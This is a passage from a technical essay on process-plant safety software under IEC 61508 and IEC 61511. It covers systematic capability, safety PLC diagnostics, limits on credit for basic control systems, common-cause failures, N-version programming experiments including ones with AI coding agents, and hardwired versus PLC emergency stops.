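The required independence of the assessors also rises with the SIL. At SIL 1, a person separate from the project is enough. SIL 2 calls for an independent person or department, and SIL 3 for an independent department or organisation. At both levels, the stricter choice applies to designs that are novel, complex or unfamiliar to the developer. An independent person from the same department is "not recommended" at SIL 3. At SIL 4, the assessors should come from an independent organisation.

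The case for graded rigour rests on the claim in IEC's draft that techniques marked HR (highly recommended) prevent or control faults better than those marked R (recommended), other things being equal. But the draft gives no formula for combining techniques and warns that choosing them from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity. It advises assessors to also consider whether the developers fully understand the methods and whether the methods suit the problem. The tables are therefore best seen as a record of professional judgement, and a team that merely ticks off each row may still write a poor program.

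### Systematic capability

A manufacturer can follow these rules for a controller without knowing which plant will buy it. Since 2010, IEC 61508 has used systematic capability (SC), rated from 1 to 4, to state how far this work supports a given SIL. SC measures confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults for the corresponding SIL, provided that the user follows the element's safety manual.

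SIL applies to a complete safety function, such as closing the inlet valve on high pressure, and SC applies to a component, so buying an SC 3 controller does not give the vessel a SIL 3 trip. The sensor and valve also need suitable systematic capability, and the whole function has to meet the limits on PFDavg and redundancy. If engineers don't follow the controller's safety manual, for instance by using a programming feature it forbids, they can no longer rely on the controller's SC rating.

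The draft third edition of IEC 61508-3, which the British standards body published for comment, makes the distinction clearer. In its scope, IEC grades techniques "against the required systematic capability", whereas the scope of the 1997 draft graded them by SIL.

SC also makes strict development affordable. Control Design notes that some of the methods would be too expensive for ordinary software suppliers. A safety PLC maker can pay for them once, have an outside body certify the result, and spread the cost over thousands of controllers. Each plant then only has to assure its own, much smaller program.

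### Configuring a certified controller under IEC 61511

Plant engineers seldom write code in the usual sense. IEC 61511-1 distinguishes three kinds of programming language by how much freedom they give the user. In a fixed program language, the user can only adjust settings, such as the range of a pressure transmitter. A limited variability language lets the user combine ready-made functions from a library, usually in a diagram. A full variability language, such as C or Ada, can express almost any program.

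IEC 61511's rules for application programs cover fixed program languages and limited variability languages up to SIL 3, while IEC 61508-3 covers full variability languages.

The restriction removes opportunities for error. An engineer who connects a certified two-out-of-three voting block to a certified comparison block does not manage memory or write the voting logic. Many faults that a C programmer could introduce are then impossible or at least much less likely. The engineer can still connect the wrong transmitter or enter the wrong limit, so the standard adds requirements for the application program:

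- Every part of the program must run in every cycle, unless the safety manual supports an exception.
- After a trip, the process must stay in its safe state until someone resets it, even if the power fails and returns, unless the safety requirements state otherwise.
- If the program also contains non-safety functions, all of it must meet the standard, and the engineers must show that those functions cannot interfere with the trips.
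- A competent person who did not take part in the original development must review the program.
- Tests must exercise all parts of the program and include failure conditions, such as an invalid reading.

Library functions also need justification. They can comply with IEC 61508, or the plant can document satisfactory use in a similar environment. In both cases, the engineers must show that unused functions do no harm.

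A controller's safety manual sets specific limits based on these principles. Lundteigen describes the rules for System 800xA, a control system from the automation company ABB. TÜV SÜD has certified the system's safety controller under both standards.

| Language | Form | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Function Block Diagram | Blocks joined by lines | Up to SIL 3 |
| Structured Text | Written statements | Up to SIL 3, without loops, parallel execution or returns |
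| Sequential Function Chart | Flow chart of steps and transitions | Up to SIL 2 |

The ban on loops, for example, makes it much easier to work out how long a program takes to run. A loop might repeat more often than its author expected and delay the rest of the program, perhaps past the time by which the trip has to act. Without loops, the program runs through its statements once per cycle.

ABB's programming tool enforces many of its rules. Depending on the rule and the SIL, the tool may allow a violation, issue a warning that the engineer has to acknowledge, or report an error that prevents the program from being loaded into the controller. Such checks are more dependable than written instructions, which an engineer can overlook. But the tool cannot check whether a pressure limit is right for the vessel.

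### Control of changes

Another objection from the 1980s was that software is too easy to alter. The standards respond by making changes slower. Typing in a higher pressure limit for the vessel takes seconds, but first somebody has to work out which parts of the program and which other functions the change affects, and what the team must redesign and retest. Lundteigen notes that a new limit may require the plant to revise its original hazard assessment. IEC 61511 also calls for version control, a history of changes, and procedures for backing up and restoring the program. According to Generowicz, the 2016 edition added an independent safety assessment before anyone implements a modification.

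Manufacturers face similar rules for the controller's embedded software. The 61508 Association expects assessors to check that the manufacturer controls its compilers and test tools as well as its code, and that it can rebuild earlier versions. The manufacturer also needs a way to confirm that an update has completely replaced the old software.

These procedures work only if people follow them, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Generowicz writes that plant owners in particular have largely ignored the management of functional safety. He adds that poorly controlled modifications, missing documents and bypassed safeguards keep appearing in reports on major accidents. Relay trips are subject to the same problems, so this is only partly an argument against software, but there is more to change in a program than in a small relay circuit.

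### What a safety PLC adds

An ordinary PLC can read a pressure and close a valve, but it is not built to fail safely when its processor freezes or a memory cell changes value. A safety PLC has redundant channels, tests its own parts, and reacts in a defined way when a test finds a fault.

In a two-channel design, two processors run the trip logic and compare their results. If only one signals a trip, the controller can switch off its output and close the valve. This is safe, but a single faulty channel then stops production. With three channels, the controller can follow the majority, raise an alarm and keep the plant running while technicians replace the faulty module.

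Comparison may not reveal a fault that has yet to affect a result, so the controller also tests itself continually. A catalogue of techniques in part 7 of the standard, which IEC published in 2000, includes several kinds of test:

- Processor tests run known patterns through the circuits and check the answers.
- Memory tests write patterns, such as alternating ones and zeros, and read them back.
- A watchdog is a separate timer that the program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and the controller goes to its safe state.
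- Monitored outputs let the controller confirm that an output has really switched off when the program commanded it.

According to Control Design, safety PLCs also check that essential steps run in the correct order, and they keep duplicate copies of critical data and compare them before use. During certification, outside engineers insert hardware faults to see whether the controller reacts safely, and testers deliberately corrupt its programs. According to the article, SIL 3 controllers detect more than 99% of potentially dangerous failures of their internal components.

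The benefit shows up in the formula for PFDavg. If diagnostics detect a share DC of dangerous hardware faults and the controller trips at once when they do, only the remaining faults stay hidden until the next test:

PFDavg ≈ (1 − DC) × λτ / 2

A controller that develops one dangerous fault in 50 years and gets a full test every year has a PFDavg of 0.01 without diagnostics. With a DC of 99%, this falls to 0.01 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.0001. A relay circuit with the same failure rate would need a test about every three and a half days to match that.

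This calculation assumes that the controller trips the plant as soon as it detects a fault. If a single-channel controller only raises an alarm and the plant runs unprotected for three days during each repair, this adds about 0.00016 to the PFDavg, more than the hidden faults contribute. How the system responds to a fault therefore matters as much as whether it detects it. One item on Lundteigen's sample checklist for assessors is whether the program shuts the system down automatically if nobody repairs a fault within the permitted time. If a faulty input does not cause a trip, the alarm must be safety-critical, and the operators' procedures must define the response.

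None of these checks would find a wrong pressure limit, because both channels would read it from the same program and their results would match. The 99% figure is therefore of little use for estimating how often a safety PLC will fail because of its software.

### What changes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508-3, like that of part 1, is awaiting publication. IEC lists new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, and for developers' software tools. Two other changes affect how makers build controllers.

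The first concerns pre-existing software. A safety PLC may contain an operating system or a communications library that other people wrote, perhaps without following IEC 61508. The PLC's maker can't apply the V-shaped lifecycle to software that has already been written, so it needs other evidence that the software is good enough. IEC published a separate technical specification for this in 2016. The third edition moves that specification's requirements into the main text and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4, the grades for the most demanding functions.

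A long record of successful use is one possible kind of evidence, but it is hard to collect. Lundteigen cites exida's suggestion that data on a device's failure rate should cover 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. It would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. A software upgrade can invalidate the record. Even without an upgrade, years of normal operation reveal little about code that runs only during a rare emergency.

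The second change moves software failure analysis to an earlier phase. In this analysis, engineers consider how each part of the software might fail, for example by giving a wrong or late answer, and trace the effect on the safety function. Until now the standard has placed this analysis in the functional safety assessment, where assessors judge the developers' work. The third edition makes it part of architecture design. If engineers find that one faulty module could block all three pressure readings, the designers can separate the readings before anyone writes the code.

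## Why ordinary control software earns little credit, and how separate it must be

Engineers often program the basic process control system (BPCS) to turn down a burner or sound an alarm when something goes wrong. These functions prevent accidents, but they don't have to meet the strict rules for trips, so IEC 61511-1 limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for them. Clause 9.3 sets the limits, and clause 9.4 deals with causes that could disable several protections at once.

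### The ceiling of ten

Clause 9.3 lets a company count the BPCS as a protection layer but caps the claim at an RRF of 10, which corresponds to the 0.1 limit in LOPA. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a company that wants to claim more must design and manage the BPCS to the full standard.

The cap is 10 because SIL 1 starts just above it. A company that claimed an RRF of 20 for an alarm in the BPCS would be claiming SIL 1 performance without doing the work that SIL 1 requires.

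A similar limit applies when the BPCS itself starts a dangerous event. The assumed rate of such events may not be lower than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, which companies usually round to once in ten years. According to the guidelines in part 2 of the 2003 edition, a lower rate would fall in the range reserved for safety functions.

Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that helps develop the standard, calls this rate "really pessimistic". At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten such failures a year, more than he thinks plants actually see. He still defends the limit, partly because plants control changes to the BPCS loosely. For example, an operator can usually switch a loop to manual without a formal review, and the loop then won't respond if the process is upset. Many control systems may well do better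 than the limits imply, but their owners have not done the work to show it.

The 2003 edition had a similar cap but said nothing about how many BPCS layers a company could claim.

| | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| RRF allowed without meeting the standard | Below 10 | 10 or less |
| Condition for claiming more than 10 | Design the BPCS to the standard | Design and manage the BPCS to the standard |
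| BPCS layers per accident sequence | No stated limit | One if the BPCS started the event, two if it did not |

Read literally, the 2003 wording covered claims below 10 and above 10, but not a claim of exactly 10. The change made little practical difference because, according to Marszal, most LOPA procedures had used 10 since the early 1990s.

A company gets this credit only if the function acts against the specific hazard and the company documents it, tests it, protects it from tampering and reviews any changes. If the layer is an alarm, the 2003 guidelines also call for a documented response, a trained operator and enough time to act.

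### One layer or two on a fired heater

Marszal illustrates the layer count with a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. A burst tube might do only minor damage if it carries water, but it could kill people in a refinery unit that holds hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulphide at over 1,000 pounds per square inch (about 70 bar).

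The heater's trip shuts off the fuel gas when the flow is low. Restarting is slow and expensive, because operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burners. The tubes can usually survive for many minutes without flow, so some companies delay the trip and let the BPCS act first. The BPCS turns the fuel valve down to "minimum fire", a flame too small to damage the tubes, until the flow returns. It also sounds an alarm if the tube walls get too hot, so an operator can intervene.

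How many of these functions count depends on why the flow stopped:

- If a pump fails and the BPCS does not control that pump, the company may claim two BPCS layers. Both the cutback and the alarm count.
- If the flow control loop fails, the BPCS started the event, and the company may claim only one layer. This will probably have to be the alarm, because the cutback usually relies on the same flow sensor as the loop.

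Clause 9.3 allows credit for another BPCS function if that function is separate enough from the loop that failed. The LOPA rule described earlier is stricter and gives the BPCS no credit for an event it caused.

The layer count can change the SIL of the trip. Suppose that the pump fails once in five years, the flow loop fails once in ten, and the company can accept a burst tube once in 10,000 years. With two layers credited against the pump failure and one against the loop failure, the trip faces

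0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.012 demands per year

and needs an RRF of 120, which is SIL 2. If the team wrongly counted both layers in both cases, it would calculate 0.003 demands per year and an RRF of 30, which is only SIL 1. A trip built to that lower figure would let a tube burst about once in 2,500 years, four times as often as the company accepts.

### Why two layers can reach 100 but three cannot reach 1,000

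Strict independence would allow only one item in each accident sequence to go through the BPCS. According to Marszal, the committee considered that too restrictive and settled on two. He had already recommended that limit based on fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident.

A simple formula shows why the count stops there. Suppose that several BPCS layers share a processor, but each has its own sensor, input card, output card and final device. The processor fails on demand with probability c, which disables every layer. If it works, the layers all fail only if each one's own devices fail, with probability p per layer. For n layers, the combined probability of failure on demand is

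PFD = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The results for c = 0.002 and p = 0.08, which are illustrative values, are:

| BPCS layers | PFD | RRF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0818 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.0084 | 119 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 398 |

Two layers therefore justify a combined claim of 100, but three do not justify 1,000. More layers would add little, because the shared processor keeps the RRF below 1/c, or 500.

Even two layers need some margin. If each layer's own devices failed on one demand in ten, the pair would reach an RRF of only about 83. Sharing more equipment lowers the RRF further. If the two layers also shared a sensor that accounts for 0.03 of the 0.08, c would rise to about 0.032, p would fall to about 0.05, and the combined RRF would be about 29.

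Clause 9.3 therefore requires each BPCS layer to be separate enough from the initiating cause and from the other layer that anything they share does not undermine the claimed risk reduction. A note lists what to check, including processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, program databases, engineering tools and bypass tools. Marszal's rule of thumb is to share the processor and nothing else. One example in the 2003 guidelines is stricter and puts a pressure loop on a different controller from the flow loop whose failure started the event.

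Many control systems have a spare controller on hot standby, ready to take over if the main one fails. Using the spare for one of the layers does not solve the problem of the shared processor, because under the standard the two controllers are not independent. They share a backplane (the circuit board that connects the modules), diagnostic firmware and the mechanism that switches between them. The standby also takes over only if something detects a fault in the main controller, so it stays idle if the main controller freezes without any sign of trouble.

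Marszal concludes that such a control system "is not redundant", even if its vendor says it is, because its controllers do not run side by side and compare results as the channels of a safety PLC do. A standby is still worth having because it keeps the plant running through many faults, but it does not address hidden faults, which matter most for c.

### Assessing common causes

Clause 9.4 extends the question to all protection layers, including trips and relief valves. Engineers must assess whether common-cause and other dependent failures are rare enough compared with the risk reduction the layers must provide. They have to consider how independent and different the layers are, how far apart the equipment is, and what could simultaneously disable several layers, or a layer and the BPCS.

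Separate equipment can still fail from the same cause. Two pressure sensors connected to a vessel at different points may both clog with the same sticky material, which could also block the relief valve. A single bypass switch may disable several trips, and someone may forget to switch it back. Buying the sensors from different manufacturers helps against a design fault, but the 2003 guidelines warn that it may achieve little if both are connected to the process in the same way.

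Under the guidelines, engineers can address a common cause by changing the design, usually by using different technologies or placing equipment further apart, or they can include it in the risk calculation. Changing the design is usually preferable. The guidelines also warn that common causes may dominate the failure probability at SIL 3 and above.

An example in the guidelines shows why duplicating a good system adds less than it appears to. The SIS in the example has three transmitters, three logic channels and two final elements. Its PFDavg is 0.000305, which gives an RRF of about 3,300. The guidelines say it is incorrect to multiply the figures for two such systems, which would give an RRF of more than 10 million. The systems would have the same specification, use similar technology and perhaps be subject to the same maintenance mistakes. If these shared causes disabled both systems on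 one demand in 10,000, the combined RRF could not exceed 10,000.

The guidelines suggest a much simpler second system with a single switch, relay logic and one final element. Its risk reduction factor (RRF) is about 130, which brings the theoretical combined RRF of the two systems to 430,000. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the systems share some causes of failure. This is a good argument for a hardwired backup, since a cheap relay circuit that differs from the main system may add more protection than a second copy of an expensive main system.

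The assessment can usually be qualitative, unless the instruments together have to provide very high risk reduction. Angela Summers, the president of SIS-TECH, says in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* that claims of a risk reduction factor above 10,000 need a quantitative analysis of systematic failures. Kenexis explains that the total includes BPCS functions and hardwired shutdowns as well as programmable trips, so a company cannot avoid the analysis by spreading the claim over different kinds of equipment.

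### Separating the trip from the control system

If the BPCS does not meet the standard, the 2003 text requires it to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. The separation need not be complete, so the two may exchange operating information, and may even share a device, provided that a BPCS failure cannot disable the trip.

The text is stricter about a device whose failure would also create a demand on the trip. The BPCS and the trip may share it only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose the control loop and the trip on the example vessel share a transmitter whose reading sticks at a low value once in 50 years. The stuck reading causes the overpressure and also disables the trip, so only the relief valve is left. If the valve fails on one demand in 20, this fault alone leads to an accident once every 1,000 years, ten times the target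 rate of one in 10,000 years. Improving the trip's logic solver would not lower this rate.

The text also calls for a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the shutdown valves independently of the logic solver, unless the plant's safety requirements specify otherwise.

### Strict separation and integrated platforms

Today the argument is mostly about logic solvers and the networks and tools around them. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements:

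| Arrangement | What the BPCS and SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and they often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes an engineering workstation, but not a logic solver |
| Common | A logic solver, though sometimes with separate processors inside it |

The association called air-gapped systems a "legacy concept". By 2017 integrated systems were spreading, while common ones were still few.

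One reason for strict separation is that engineers change the BPCS far more often than the SIS, and each change to shared equipment could affect a trip. Separation also makes it easier to test the SIS, secure it, and show that it is independent. The association notes that cybersecurity risks grow with integration. The Triton intruders reached the safety controllers through an engineering workstation. If that workstation had also served the BPCS, they could have used it both to cause a dangerous upset and to disable the trip.

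Supporters of integration can reply that buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independence. Different design teams give some assurance, but the suppliers might still buy the same chip or communications software. The maker of an integrated platform knows what its two controllers share, so it can build in differences between them and have an outside body check the result. An integrated platform also gives plant staff fewer tools to learn, which may prevent some mistakes.

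Integrated systems with separate logic solvers seem defensible on this evidence, if the plant controls access to the workstation and puts a firewall between the networks. A shared logic solver is harder to justify, because control and safety programs may run on the same processor. The association says this arrangement may need "significant additional organisational and technical measures".

With integrated and common systems, one team may design, modify and maintain both the BPCS and the SIS, and could make the same mistake in each. The association therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers. An outside body that certifies a controller cannot check these measures, because they depend on how each plant organises its work.

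### When two elements count as N+1

IEC 61508 gives some credit for combining independent components. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity What You Need to Know* explains the rule, which is in part 2 of the standard's 2010 edition. Two elements that each have systematic capability N may together count as having capability N+1 if they meet two conditions. A systematic fault in one must not defeat the safety function unless the other also has a systematic fault, and a common-cause analysis must show that the elements are sufficiently independent. Ricque's *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* (2013), a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes a nearly identical rule for the process industry.

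For example, two different SC 2 controllers that can each close the inlet valve might together support a SIL 3 trip. Two copies of the same controller running the same program would not qualify. *Rationale*, from the chip manufacturer Microchip, adds that designers may use the rule only once, so they cannot combine four SC 1 elements into two SC 2 pairs and then claim SC 3 for the whole.

The rule gives less credit for a second element than multiplying failure probabilities would. If two channels each failed on one demand in 200, a SIL 2 figure, and failed independently, both would fail on one demand in 40,000. That is in the SIL 4 range, but the rule allows only SC 3. The comparison is loose because systematic capability is not a probability, but since each SIL spans a factor of ten, the rule in effect credits a second element with roughly a tenfold improvement.

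### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In multi-version, or N-version, programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Its supporters assumed that the versions would rarely fail on the same input.

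The experiment had three stages:

1. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a program from the same specification. It had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.
2. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.
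3. The researchers ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Had the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. At the 99% confidence level, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

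Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

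Their published counts also allow a rough test of the N+1 rule. The average program failed on about one input in 1,400, and the average pair failed together on about one in 77,000, so a second program reduced failures by a factor of about 54. The rule roughly assumes a factor of ten, and the factor would have been about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently.

Pairs of programs differed widely around the average. One of the Virginia programs failed on 71 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all 71 of them too. Adding the California program as a backup would have prevented none of those failures, even though its author studied at a different university. The N+1 rule is therefore reasonable only if engineers do the common-cause analysis carefully for the particular pair they want to use, rather than relying on separate authorship.

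### The dispute and later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said it tested a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

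Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their critics had not reported how often this happened. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that identical faults made up a much larger share of the faults found after acceptance in the UCLA experiment, where testing found only five faults, including one identical pair. The sample is tiny, but it fits the idea that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

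Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued more convincingly that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any failures on the same input. They replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. This is true of an interceptor, but a trip can shut the plant down whenever its two channels disagree. The experiment may therefore overstate the danger for such trips. Its result still applies to faults that make both channels wrongly classify the pressure as normal.

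*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a larger follow-up led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. Its authors included Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. According to Knight and Leveson, the programmers used a method close to the one at UCLA, and the researchers again found that failures were not independent. This weakens the objection that poor student work explained the 1986 result.

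Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics suggested. They wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that multiple versions could still be useful if engineers did not assume that the versions failed independently when predicting reliability.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

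Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. This is only a threefold improvement, and much of it came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. Many of the others made the same geometric mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

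A broader study supports the same conclusion. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%. A developer who used the same model to write the software for both channels of a trip would therefore have a weak case for claiming N+1.

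## Do hardwired trips fail less often?

Supporters of hardwired trips and supporters of safety PLCs each claim better reliability. A fair test compares the same function built both ways. *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems* (Sammarco, 2007) does this for emergency stops on mining machines. By its figures, a hardwired stop and one with a safety PLC are almost equally likely to fail, while one with an ordinary PLC is clearly more likely to fail.

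These results are calculated from assumed hardware failure rates. Records of real failures also reflect software errors and human mistakes, but the systems they cover are rarely comparable.

### Four emergency stops for a mining machine

Sammarco (2005) introduced the example in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, a guide for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American government research body. A continuous mining machine cuts coal underground. It runs on crawler tracks and can crush a worker if it moves unexpectedly. The worker stops it by pressing a red button, which opens the main circuit breaker and cuts all power. The button corresponds to the pressure sensor on the example vessel, and the breaker corresponds to the shutdown valve. The main difference is that a person has to start the shutdown.

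| Design | PFDavg | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired, one switch | 0.00228 | SIL 2 |
| Hardwired, two switches | 0.000531 | SIL 3 |
| Generic PLC, two switches | About 0.0053 | SIL 1 |
| Safety PLC, two switches | 0.000588 | SIL 3 |

The figure for the generic PLC follows from the failure rates in the 2005 guide. In the hardwired designs, a wire runs straight from the button to the breaker. Sammarco treats this wire as the logic solver, so he is comparing a computer with the simplest possible logic. A relay circuit that votes among several sensors has more parts that can fail.

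### The hardwired figures by hand

The first result follows from the formula λτ / 2 alone, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and τ is the time between tests. Sammarco assumes one test a year, so τ is 8,760 hours. The switch fails dangerously 0.40 times per million hours and the breaker 0.12 times.

- Switch: 0.00000040 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00175
- Breaker: 0.00000012 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00053

The wire adds almost nothing, and the total is 0.00228.

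With two switches in series, either can stop the machine, so both have to be dead for the function to fail. At time t after a test, each switch is dead with probability λt, and both are dead with probability (λt)². The average of this over the test interval is

PFDavg ≈ (λτ)² / 3

which gives 0.0000041 for the pair. Adding the breaker and the wire gives 0.00053, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

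Adding the second switch makes the switches about 430 times less likely to fail, but the whole function improves only about fourfold because the single breaker now accounts for 99% of the total probability of failure. The two SIL 3 results are so close because the safety PLC design has the same breaker.

Both results therefore depend heavily on the breaker's assumed failure rate. Sammarco assumes that 8% of breaker failures are dangerous. If the true share were 16%, the breaker alone would contribute 0.00105, and both designs would drop to SIL 2.

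The formula for two switches also assumes that they fail independently. If 5% of dangerous switch faults disabled both, perhaps because water got into a shared housing, this would add about 0.00009. That is more than the difference between the hardwired design and the one with a safety PLC, so the figures don't show that either is more reliable.

The 2007 paper contains two errors. It lists the wire's failure probability as 4.38 × 10⁻⁶, but the failure rate it uses implies 4.38 × 10⁻⁷. The 2005 guide had assumed a rate ten times higher, so Sammarco probably changed the rate and kept the old result. The total failure probability is still right because the wire contributes so little to it. The second error matters more to someone who reads only the abstract, which describes the PLC design as simpler. According to the conclusions, the hardwired design needs fewer resources. The conclusions fit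 the guide better, where adding one SIL 3 function to the machine's existing PLC meant replacing the whole controller with a more expensive certified one, even though the old one was good enough for control.

### Why the generic PLC drops to SIL 1

A PFDavg of 0.0053 lies in the SIL 2 band, so the generic PLC would reach SIL 2 on probability alone, but the architectural constraints in IEC 61508 limit it to SIL 1. These constraints cap the SIL that can be claimed for a subsystem based on its type, its safe failure fraction and its hardware fault tolerance (the number of dangerous faults it can have and still work). A single device has a tolerance of zero, and a pair in which either device can trigger the trip has a tolerance of one.

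In terms of failure rates, the safe failure fraction (SFF) is

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

where λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden. According to Lundteigen, a safe failure counts only if it actually brings about the safe state, so designers may not raise the fraction by including faults that have no effect. A detected dangerous failure counts only if the system then goes to its safe state or someone repairs it quickly enough.

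The table gives the highest SIL allowed for Type A devices, such as relays, and Type B devices, such as PLCs.

| SFF | Type A, tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 | Type B, tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | Not allowed / SIL 1 / 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 99% and above | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

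The generic PLC in the guide fails 3.80 times per million hours. Of these failures, 2.11 are safe and 1.69 are dangerous, and its diagnostics detect 35% of the dangerous ones, or 0.59. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is therefore (2.11 + 0.59) / 3.80, or 71%. For a single Type B device, that allows only SIL 1. Adding switches or breakers would not raise that limit, because the component with the lowest SIL limit determines the limit for the whole function.

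The designer could add a second PLC to reach SIL 2, or a third to reach SIL 3, provided that any one of them can stop the machine. Better diagnostics would also work. A single controller with these failure rates would need to detect about 78% of its dangerous failures for SIL 2 and 98% for SIL 3, which safety PLCs are built to do.

The hardwired design with two switches passes, though the guide simplifies the check. Sammarco calculates one SFF of 79% for the switches, wire and breaker together and credits the system with a fault tolerance of one, although it has only one breaker. Lundteigen applies the limits to each subsystem separately, and the design also passes by that method. The breaker has an SFF of 92%, enough for a single Type A device at SIL 3. The switches have an SFF of exactly 60%, the lowest value at which a pair can reach SIL 3.

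The SFF is a crude measure, however. If the generic PLC produced 9.3 safe failures per million hours instead of 2.11, its SFF would rise to 90% and it would qualify for SIL 2. Yet it would be just as likely to fail dangerously, and it would stop the machine for no reason more than four times as often.

The standard also offers a second route for devices with an extensive operating record. Under it, the SFF and the device's type don't matter, and a low-demand SIL 2 function needs no redundancy. But the calculation has to allow for uncertainty in the failure rates, which raises the PFDavg. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 trip needs two pressure transmitters under the first route and only one under the second. The same equipment can qualify for different levels depending on the evidence available, so the generic PLC's SIL 1 partly reflects how little evidence its users have about it.

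### False stops, slow workers and software

A trip can also fail by stopping a healthy machine, and redundancy often makes this more frequent. If every safe failure in the guide's figures stops the machine, the single-switch design falsely stops a machine about once in 57 years, the two-switch design about once in 44 years, and the generic PLC about once in 24 years. Across the 30 machines in the guide's example, that is a false stop roughly every year and a half with two hardwired switches and about every ten months with the generic PLC. The hardwired designs cause fewer false stops, though none of these rates would disrupt a mine much.

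Requiring both switches to open before the machine stops would reduce false stops, but a failure of either switch could then prevent a necessary one. In the guide's example, a single switch fails dangerously once in ten years, and requiring two such switches to open doubles that rate.

The person who presses the button is much less reliable than any of the equipment. They may not notice the danger, or may be unable to reach the button in time. Sammarco puts the probability of human error at 0.15. Including this error, the single-switch design fails on 15.2% of demands and the two-switch design on 15.0%, so neither reaches SIL 1. A control-room alarm that relies on an operator has the same problem, but an automatic trip on a process vessel does not.

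The most serious omission is software. The guide's examples cover only random hardware failures, so the results for the two PLC designs assume that their programs have no errors. The safety PLC design would no longer meet SIL 3 if software faults made it fail on more than about one additional demand in 2,400. The hardwired results also leave out wiring and specification errors, although there are few chances to make them in a circuit with two switches and a wire.

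The guide gives one example of this risk, in which a company replaced a simple hardwired protection system with a PLC-based one. Faults followed because the new design was more complex and its designers had not considered the new kinds of error it made possible. The example illustrates the danger of careless conversion, but one case cannot show how common the problem is.

### Sensors, logic solvers and valves in the field

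Calculations like these need failure rates, and the best source is equipment in service. An important collection for process plants is *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF that draws on about 30,000 maintenance notifications from the Norwegian petroleum industry. Mathilde Cot of the energy company Equinor says in SINTEF's *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment* that Equinor supplied much of the data, paid particular attention to dangerous failures that had gone undetected, and recommends the handbook for its own SIL calculations.

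The handbook has separate data for input devices, logic solvers and final elements. This is more useful than one percentage for each across the whole industry, because the shares depend on how a function is built. Sammarco's four designs show how much they can vary:

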